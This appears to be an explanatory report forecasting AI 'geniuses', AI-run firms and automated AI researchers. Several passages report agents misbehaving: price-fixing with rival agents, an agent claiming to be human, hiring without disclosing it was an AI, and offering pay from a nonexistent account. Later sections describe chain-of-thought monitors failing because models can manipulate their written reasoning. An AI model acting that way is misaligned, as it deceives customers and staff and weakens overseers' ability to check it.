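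Amodei is also optimistic about clinical trials. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small effects take many patients to detect. As a rule, a trial of a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many people. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked very well, in nine months. He expects that if the geniuses design more effective drugs, a drug could get through the process in about a year.

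He makes a good case that more talent would speed up biology, but he gives no reason to expect a tenfold speedup rather than a threefold or thirtyfold one. Aschenbrenner's estimate for AI research, a decade of progress in a year or less, is also about tenfold, though AI researchers do not have to wait for cells to grow.

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, thought Amodei's essay was too cautious. One complained that he seems to imagine AIs only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that the other limits will reduce the effect. This reader still disagreed, because the country could put far more thought into each bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any topic, and doubted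 that anyone could be confident it would find no way around them. Past examples can't settle the disagreement, since every known case of a slow experiment comes from a world with only human scientists.

### From research aid to security threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He then asked what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

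The country might have hostile aims. If it followed orders, terrorists might use some of its people to cause destruction on a much larger scale. A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. Even if it took part peacefully in the world economy, it could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people. It might also change the world so fast that societies become unstable.

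The numbers are less precise than in the definition. In one sentence, Amodei writes both that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country takes ten actions for each one humans take. At the lower rate, 50 million geniuses would do as many hours of work as 500 million people.

Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. Another difference is that fifty million people disagree with each other, and some would refuse a criminal order, while copies of one model are likely to share the same weaknesses. A trick that persuades one copy to help a terrorist may well work on the rest.

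His five limits also offer less protection against harm than they might seem to. An attack on computer systems doesn't have to pass through laboratories and clinical trials, as a cure does. Amodei argues that the geniuses could act in the physical world without bodies of their own, because they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, and because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. A forecaster could therefore accept his cautious estimate for medicine and still expect the security threat to develop quickly.

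### The date of the capability and the date of the revenue

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In February he told Patel that he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, which he called more like 50/50, that it would come within one to three years.

Amodei divided the remaining 10% roughly equally between disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and tasks whose results are hard to verify. A developer can reward a model when its code passes a test, but no such test exists for a plan to reach Mars, a good novel or a discovery like CRISPR. He says that models already apply much of what they learn from checkable tasks to those that are hard to check, and is almost certain that this will be enough.

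He is less sure when revenue will follow. He thinks AI companies could take one or two years after the capability exists, or at most five, to reach trillions of dollars in revenue, and he finds it hard to imagine this not happening before 2030. In medicine, for example, there may be a delay because even after an AI has found a cure, someone has to manufacture the drug, get it approved and deliver it. The COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, by his account, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after a vaccine became available.

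AI companies must reserve data centers a year or two in advance, so the delay affects how much computing power they can safely buy. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to buying $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027 and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with the forecast. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a country of actual human geniuses, and that if firms like JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, the geniuses could start their own. He suspected that he and Amodei meant different things by "genius".

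Patel is right that such workers would not have to wait for customers to reorganize. But a drug company founded by geniuses would still have to run trials, and misjudging the date by a year could ruin a company that had already signed contracts for the computers. Amodei can therefore buy computers cautiously without doubting that the geniuses are coming, and AI companies' spending is a poor guide to when their leaders expect the capability. Amodei offers a simpler sign that it has arrived, saying that everyone in Washington would know if the country existed.

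### The objection that models are obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote in *The Einstein AI model* in 2025 that *Machines of Loving Grace* amazed him when he first read it, but that much of it seemed like wishful thinking when he read it again.

Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict what his examiners would ask. When he began a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that was not already in a book, apart from useless variations, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building models with the same weakness. These "yes-men on servers" will be excellent at answering questions but unlikely to challenge textbook knowledge, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun. Difficult benchmarks would not reveal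 this weakness, because their questions already have known answers.

Wolf and Amodei both think that one or two great discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei thinks the 25-year delay in repurposing it shows that biology needed more clever people to make connections. Wolf thinks more clever people of the usual kind would not have helped, because everyone knew CRISPR as part of a bacterial immune system and someone had to imagine it as something else.

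Suppose biologists know of 10,000 natural mechanisms and 1,000 medical needs. A country of a million diligent students could examine all ten million possible pairs at ten pairs each. If discovering CRISPR took only this kind of search, Amodei is right even if his geniuses are not very original. But someone would still have to recognize the one promising pair among millions of useless ones, often before any experiment had supported it. Wolf doubts that current methods teach this judgment. Amodei still has a similar doubt about discoveries that are hard to verify.

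Wolf expected AI models to soon produce at least one mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, but he said he would not count that as a breakthrough of Einstein's kind. He compared such a proof to a brilliant move in the board game Go, where the real achievement would have been inventing the game. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said the equivalent in science is asking original questions. He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it has not learned about, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions.

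### An economic model of genius

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) took up Amodei's phrase and asked how an influx of AI geniuses would affect other knowledge workers. In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. That answer helps less with questions further from it.

A routine worker extrapolates from what is known. At a distance d, the value of his answer is

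1 − d/q

up to a distance of q. Beyond that, a guess is too risky to act on, so he gives no answer and his value is zero. A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, but this costs more effort further from existing knowledge. The value of her answer is

1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly new knowledge is to create. If q is 0.25 and η is 2, for example, the values are:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
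|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A genius adds the most at a distance of 0.25, which is where the routine worker gives up. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore give them questions just beyond the reach of routine workers, rather than the most distant ones.

When AI geniuses become available, the manager at first treats them like the human ones, and the human geniuses move on to the most distant questions, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. Later the manager also gives AI geniuses work that routine workers used to do. If AI geniuses become nearly as efficient as human geniuses, they may displace routine workers completely.

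These results depend on Agrawal and colleagues' stated assumption that AI geniuses approach problems much as human geniuses do. If Wolf is right, Amodei's country consists of very fast routine workers, and in the model, adding a million of them would contribute nothing beyond a distance of q. The model also can't capture all of Wolf's objection, because its questions come from outside and a manager hands them out, so even its geniuses never have to think of a question.

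### Open problems in mathematics

Much of the evidence on AI originality in 2026 has come from mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the disproof as an example of the significant contributions that AI systems have made to research mathematics on their own.

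The results a company chooses to report do not show how often its models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave several models the same 68 open problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of work. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

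A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also gives results for further attempts by Astra, some with larger budgets. Counting all its attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
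| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including the failures, Epoch spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. It concluded that such breakthroughs are real but still fairly uncommon.

The repeated attempts also hint at what more copies would add. Astra solved two of the problems every time, while all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail at the same things, so a million of them are less useful than a million different mathematicians. But more copies could still help if each attempt had a small chance of success. If that chance were one in 100, all 172 attempts would fail about 18% of the time, and a company that could afford thousands of attempts would expect to solve many of the problems.

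The Lean requirement probably lowered the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain. A model could therefore find the right idea but use up its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous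 problem in theoretical computer science.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 are only about 2% of the total, but this counts only the errors people found quickly. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest, which can take months or years for a major result. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

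Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI released its August results. A mismatch is less of a worry for the 68 problems in Epoch's benchmark, because Epoch fixed their statements beforehand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) listed 17 problems as solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. Some of OpenAI's claims therefore have good support, but most of the 722 manuscripts still lack independent confirmation.

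It is harder to tell how much of the thinking was the model's own. OpenAI says it used one fixed procedure for most of the results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A fixed procedure makes it less likely that people guided the model through each proof, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

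In September, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in about 88 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, and OpenAI denied this, according to a secondhand account in Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). If the accusation were true, the result would be much weaker evidence of the model's originality.

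Some mathematicians also find the October papers very hard to follow. One opened a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him and said he would have rejected it at once if he had been reviewing it for a journal. A correct but unreadable proof settles a question but contributes less to later discoveries, because it gives other people little to build on.

In 2025, Wolf wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. The results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend, and they partly demonstrate the ability to prove unsolved theorems, which Amodei included in his definition. They do not test Wolf's main claim, because Erdős and other people posed the problems that the models answered.

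Science has many well-posed questions that nobody can yet answer, so a country of excellent problem-solvers would be valuable even if it never asked a new one. But the pace of discovery in mathematics is a poor guide to the pace Amodei hopes for in medicine, because mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and they can check a finished proof in Lean, while no comparable tool exists for checking a proposed drug.

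## OpenAI's five levels and the AI organization

Amodei's definition leaves open how millions of copies would divide their work. The fifth and last level of OpenAI's scale is AI that can do the work of an organization. A forecaster who uses this unit counts whole companies, laboratories or agencies and does not have to say how many workers each one contains.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI showed the levels to its staff at a meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. Axios gives the short definitions from an OpenAI document, and Bloomberg's report adds some detail:

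| Level | Name | OpenAI's definition | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Where OpenAI placed itself in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
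| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

OpenAI's senior leaders drew up the scale and considered it a work in progress. They planned to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback and said they might adjust the levels. Later that month the company promised on X to "share more soon", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller version since.

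The public descriptions contain no tests or thresholds. They don't specify how often an agent must succeed to reach level 3, or who decides that a system has reached it. Level 5 is the vaguest, because an organization can be a shop with six employees or a carmaker with 300,000. OpenAI has not said what size it had in mind, or whether people could still do some of the jobs. Axios suspected that AI companies were moving their hand-waving "from one set of words to another".

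The scale also leaves out AGI, the goal it was supposed to track. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or later, and thought the vagueness might be deliberate. The Decoder matched AGI with level 5, because OpenAI's charter describes AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The answer mattered commercially at the time, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licenses and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it.

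Altman defended the levels in a January 2025 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He said that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, and that he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" than asking whether or not a system is AGI.

OpenAI has since stated its main goals as dates for a research intern and an automated researcher. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He did not assign Astra a level in the remarks Siegler quotes. OpenAI seems to have stopped using the scale without withdrawing it.

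### From one system to a collective

The first four levels describe what a single system can do. The fifth refers to an organization, which is a group of people, and it's unclear whether a developer would reach that level by improving the system or by running more copies of it.

A company of 50 people who each work 40 hours puts in 2,000 hours a week. One agent that runs around the clock at 12 times human speed puts in slightly more. If it had all the necessary skills, it could do the company's work alone, and level 5 would then require a fast worker with a good memory. Fifty slower agents doing the same work would also need to be able to coordinate with each other. OpenAI's definition covers both cases.

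The order of the levels is also doubtful. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies or factories without any members who have PhDs. Agents that reliably assigned a taxi company's drivers, paid them and handled complaints would be doing the work of an organization without inventing anything, so a developer could reach level 5 before level 4.

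OpenAI's order is easier to defend if OpenAI was thinking of organizations like itself, whose main work is research, than if it meant businesses in general. Any business has to adapt, and someone has to think of new procedures when a rival halves its prices or a city changes its licensing rules. But people who run taxi companies manage this without being inventors in the usual sense.

The post concludes that the five descriptions are different applications or outcomes, and suggests that OpenAI may have arranged them as levels for marketing. Events since 2024 support the post's doubts. AI systems have solved open mathematics problems, which at least partly meets the description of level 4, although agents still fail at most freelance projects.

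Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University, said in Fanatical Futurist that the scale looked more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a roadmap to AGI, because every stage except reasoning focuses on business uses.

The forum post also objects to the label "human-level", which Bloomberg's report attached to the scale. The post draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes minds that are superhuman because they are faster, better, or combine many smaller intelligences. An AI organization would be superhuman in the third way. The post concedes that OpenAI may have meant only systems as capable as human organizations.

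The strength of this objection depends on the organization. No individual can design and build an airliner, so an AI that did an aircraft maker's work would far exceed any one person, though it would only match what people already achieve together. An AI that ran a grocery store would not have to exceed anyone. Two forecasters could therefore give very different dates for level 5 only because they disagree about which kind of organization counts.

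### A research lab in a data center

In March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expects "a whole research lab in a data center", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. OpenAI's goal for 2028 is a system of several agents that can tackle complex problems in mathematics, the natural sciences, economics and politics. Pachocki thinks data centers could eventually take over the work of entire corporations such as OpenAI or Google.

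Pachocki wants people to remain in charge and set the goals, a condition that is not in OpenAI's definition of level 5. A handful of people would then direct work that now takes a huge staff, which he warns would produce "extremely concentrated power". The head of an automated corporation would not depend, as a chief executive does today, on thousands of employees who can object, resign or talk to the press.

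According to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Pachocki does not expect AI to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028, but thinks it can transform research without that. The lab he describes could therefore exist while AI is still bad at some jobs, as long as people do those jobs. This makes it easier to achieve than an organization with no people. It is also harder to identify, because a lab where AI does half the work and one where it does 99% both fit the description.

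In the same interview, he said that AI could now do experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week to code, but that he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". Altman has also distanced himself from the most extreme version of level 5. He rejected total automation as a goal in the remark that gives TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* its title.

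### What the unit assumes

Suppose a company that imports bicycles replaces its staff with agents. One buys stock, another sells it and a third keeps the accounts. Even if each is excellent at its own job, that isn't enough to run the company.

The agents must divide the work without gaps or overlaps. If the buyer orders 400 helmets, the seller has to advertise them and the bookkeeper has to set aside money for the bill. The agents also need a shared memory, because a discount that the seller promises a customer in March still applies when the customer pays in June. An agent whose context has filled up since March needs a way to find the promise and a cue to look for it.

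Agents that run a company must keep their goals steady for months. Customers will ask for refunds and suppliers for early payment, and each request may sound reasonable. An agent that agrees to all of them will ruin the company, even if no single decision looks disastrous.

Someone must notice mistakes before they spread. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, warned in Heaven's article that error rates compound when agents chain tasks together. If a project has n steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability

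pⁿ

If a task has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 37%. If a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, that chance rises to about 90%. Human organizations can rely on fallible employees because colleagues, auditors and customers catch many of their errors, so an AI organization may gain more from good checking than from slightly better workers.

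Finally, the company needs someone who can own property, sign contracts and answer in court. If a helmet breaks and injures a cyclist, she will sue the company or its human owners, because an AI agent has no assets and cannot go to prison. An AI could do all of an organization's daily work and still leave people with this responsibility.

### The case for automated firms

In a January 2025 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel argues that the biggest advantages of AI workers are collective and come from being digital. Developers can copy, distill, merge, scale and evolve them. He claims fully automated firms will therefore grow, coordinate and improve in ways human firms cannot. He thinks this is the main change, and that people who picture a world of very smart assistants are missing it.

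Copying AI workers removes much of the cost of hiring. A company with a superb AI engineer can run another copy whenever it has spare chips, with the same skills and knowledge of the company's code. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. A company can't copy a human engineer, and it loses what she knows when she leaves. To reproduce a successful human team, managers have to start with new people.

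Distilling means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. A firm could use its best model for hard decisions and distilled versions for routine work. Merging would combine what separate copies have learned, so each copy might have the experience of all the others. A human sales team shares its experience through meetings and reports, which leave most of it out.

Automated firms could also evolve. The owner could copy the whole firm, change one procedure in each copy and keep the version that earned the most. A successful human company is hard to copy because much of what makes it work is its staff's knowledge and habits.

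Copies might also have fewer conflicts of interest. Employees sometimes hide bad news from a manager or protect their own department's budget. An AI worker has no salary to negotiate and need not compete for promotion, but training could still teach it to make its results look better than they are.

Patel's argument is strongest on hiring and training, since models can already be copied. Merging is more speculative because it depends on continual learning, which he considers the main thing models lack. Until developers solve that problem, the copies have to share experience through written notes, much as people do.

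Even an AI takes time to read notes. Suppose every agent in a firm writes a daily report of 1,000 tokens and reads everyone else's. With ten agents, each reads 9,000 tokens a day. With 1,000 agents, each reads 999,000, which would nearly fill a million-token context before it did any work. The firm would need managers or summaries to filter the information, and summaries leave things out. Using copies can make coordination much easier, but a firm with a million of them would still need some kind of structure.

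### Errors that copies share

Copying a good engineer also copies her blind spots. Suppose each checker in a company misses 10% of mistakes. If the misses are independent, only one mistake in 1,000 will get past three checkers. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, about 5% of mistakes will get past all three, and adding more copies can't reduce that below 5%.

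The same problem arises when copies estimate something, such as next month's sales, and the company averages their answers. If n estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent ones. A million are worth about five.

Nobody has measured this correlation for an AI firm, but GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at open mathematics problems suggest that it can be high.

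Human colleagues also share errors, especially if they studied the same subject or fear the same boss, so a fair comparison would not assume that people's errors are independent. An AI firm can reduce shared errors by using models from several developers or by giving the checker different information. It can also use checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as running the code or comparing the accounts with the bank balance. These checks work well for software and bookkeeping, but there is no similar test for a bad strategy.

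The issue matters for safety as well as profit. According to the summary of Heaven's article, OpenAI's main safeguard for its automated researcher is to have other language models read the researcher's written reasoning. If these monitors resemble the researcher, they may make the same errors and fail to flag its bad arguments.

### Simulated businesses

Researchers first tested agents in simulated companies. In December 2024, a group led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that imitates a small software firm with a chat system, file storage, code repository and project tracker. An agent receives 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and human resources. Some tasks require it to ask for information from colleagues, who are played by language models.

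The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in the original release and 30% in a later version of the study. One agent could not find the person it needed on the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in 2026. The benchmark also tests whether one agent can work inside an organization, which is easier than doing the work of a whole organization.

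Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can pursue one goal for a long time. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gives the agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones over a full run, which can take more than 20 million tokens.

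Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and in another it mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns did not coincide with the agent's context filling up, so a longer memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Later models have done much better. In a second version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. When Andon Labs had several agents compete in the same market, Opus 4.6 arranged with its rivals to fix prices. The agents coordinated well, but a real owner could have faced legal action for the price fixing.

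### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the test in the real world in 2025 with Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

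The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and came closer to an organization. Claudius got better tools for tracking stock and customers. A separate agent designed and sold merchandise, and another, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set financial targets. The shop largely stopped losing money.

The AI chief executive accounted for only part of the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, and the chief executive seems to have had much the same tendency to please as Claudius, the shopkeeper. Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped more, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

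A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Anthropic's employees had also tried to trick Claudius, so both agents faced more trickery than an ordinary shop would, though real companies also have to deal with people who want to cheat them.

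### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026 as a trial of an AI-run business. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired the staff. Petersson, a co-founder, says the company aims to automate "every part of the organization" and to learn from the parts that don't work.

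Luna needed the founders to sign the lease and help with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It had also hired two people without first telling them that their boss would be an AI. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so it carries the legal responsibility that an agent can't.

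After four months the shop had three employees and was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna, the AI running the shop, approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It also posted one worker's salary in a public channel and offered another an advance through a payment account it did not have.

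In August, Luna fired someone for the first time (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) attributes Luna's slowness to act to the staff handbook having "disappeared" from its working memory. A human manager might also be too lenient, but probably wouldn't forget that the company had rules about lateness.

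The financial loss is weaker evidence than the management failures. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, many new shops lose money in their first year, and the founders did not expect this one to be lucrative. There is also no human-run shop with the same budget and location to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a boom within two weeks. Two weeks is too short to show whether an agent can run a business well for months, and a café with an AI manager probably attracts some customers out of curiosity.

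Both businesses have one AI manager and human staff, so they test coordination between an agent and people more than coordination among copies. They also show that an AI organization's labor is hard to count. Kaia Rivera, who opens Andon Market each morning and stocks the shelves, says she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things. Researchers at Andon Labs review Luna's messages, and the company steps in when necessary. To work out how much labor Luna supplies, a forecaster would have to subtract the time these people spend correcting it.

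## The automated researcher

An automated researcher does one job, AI research, and can do it in a company where people do all the other jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of that job their models already do. Forecasters cannot use these figures directly, because people disagree about what the job includes.

Aschenbrenner imagines copies of a star researcher, who can come up with ideas as well as test them. OpenAI's research intern is much more modest. OpenAI defines it as a system that does well-defined research tasks while people direct it, and says some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that each part of this definition matters, including that the work lasts days rather than months.

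OpenAI says the automated researcher it plans for March 2028 would "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

| Description | What the AI does | What people do |
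|---|---|---|
| Research intern, according to OpenAI | Well-defined tasks, some worth a few days of skilled work | Direct the work |
| Automated researcher of 2028, according to OpenAI | Advances deep learning and alignment | Supervise |
| The same system, according to Kahn | Sets its own questions and runs experiments | Supervise less |
| Aschenbrenner's automated researcher | Everything a star AI researcher does | Open |
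| Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 | Builds its own successor | Nothing |

These descriptions correspond to very different levels of seniority in a human career. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how an employee's work changes with experience. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button. With more experience, she has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and she decides how to investigate it. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next. OpenAI's intern is at the first stage, or partly at the second, while a system that sets its own research questions has reached the third.

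### How much depends on supervision

Suppose a company has 500 researchers who each work 40 hours a week. Each AI project takes ten hours of a researcher's time, which she spends choosing the question, correcting the agent and judging the result. If the company has H hours of human time and each project needs s hours of it, the company can finish at most

H / s

projects a week. Here that is 20,000 / 10, or 2,000 projects. Buying more chips or speeding up the agents won't raise this limit. If each project needs only one hour of supervision, the limit rises to 20,000. If projects need none, the company can run as many as its chips allow.

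Two forecasters can therefore agree that OpenAI will meet its goal in March 2028 and still disagree tenfold about how much research will follow.

Human supervision can also be very limited. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This safety check is separate from the guidance that researchers give their own agents, but it shows how little of the agents' work people can inspect.

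Pachocki thinks supervision is getting harder. Kahn quotes his warning that OpenAI's ability to rely on models' written reasoning "is progressively diminishing". Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this reasoning, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If he is right, OpenAI may have to supervise its automated researcher closely even after it becomes skilled enough to work alone, and would then get less research from it.

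### OpenAI's evidence for the research intern

Gear Live noted that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged whether it had succeeded. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. By then, the organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, which may explain part of the increase. Heavy use suggests researchers find agents helpful, but it doesn't show what work the agents can complete.

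The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's October estimate that agents completed 35% of such tasks unaided also suggests that they often need help with tasks of this length.

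An employer would expect an intern to need help with a day's work, so these results fit the name "intern". They are weaker evidence for the "few days" in the definition, because even eight hours is only one working day. OpenAI's definition does not specify how often the system must succeed at the longer tasks.

The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder ones as the models improved, the figures understate the improvement.

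OpenAI used a list of tasks from Epoch AI to see which parts of research the agents were doing. The list divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analyzing results, and communicating them. Agents did more work in every category in August than in January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens they produced.

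Counting tokens understates the importance of planning. A manager can cancel a project in one sentence, while the code for it may take 100,000 tokens. Even an AI that made all the important decisions would spend most of its tokens on other work. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so planning's small share of tokens probably does reflect who makes the decisions.

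Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is good evidence that agents can do the work of a useful technical assistant, but it has little bearing on whether they can decide which experiment to run.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

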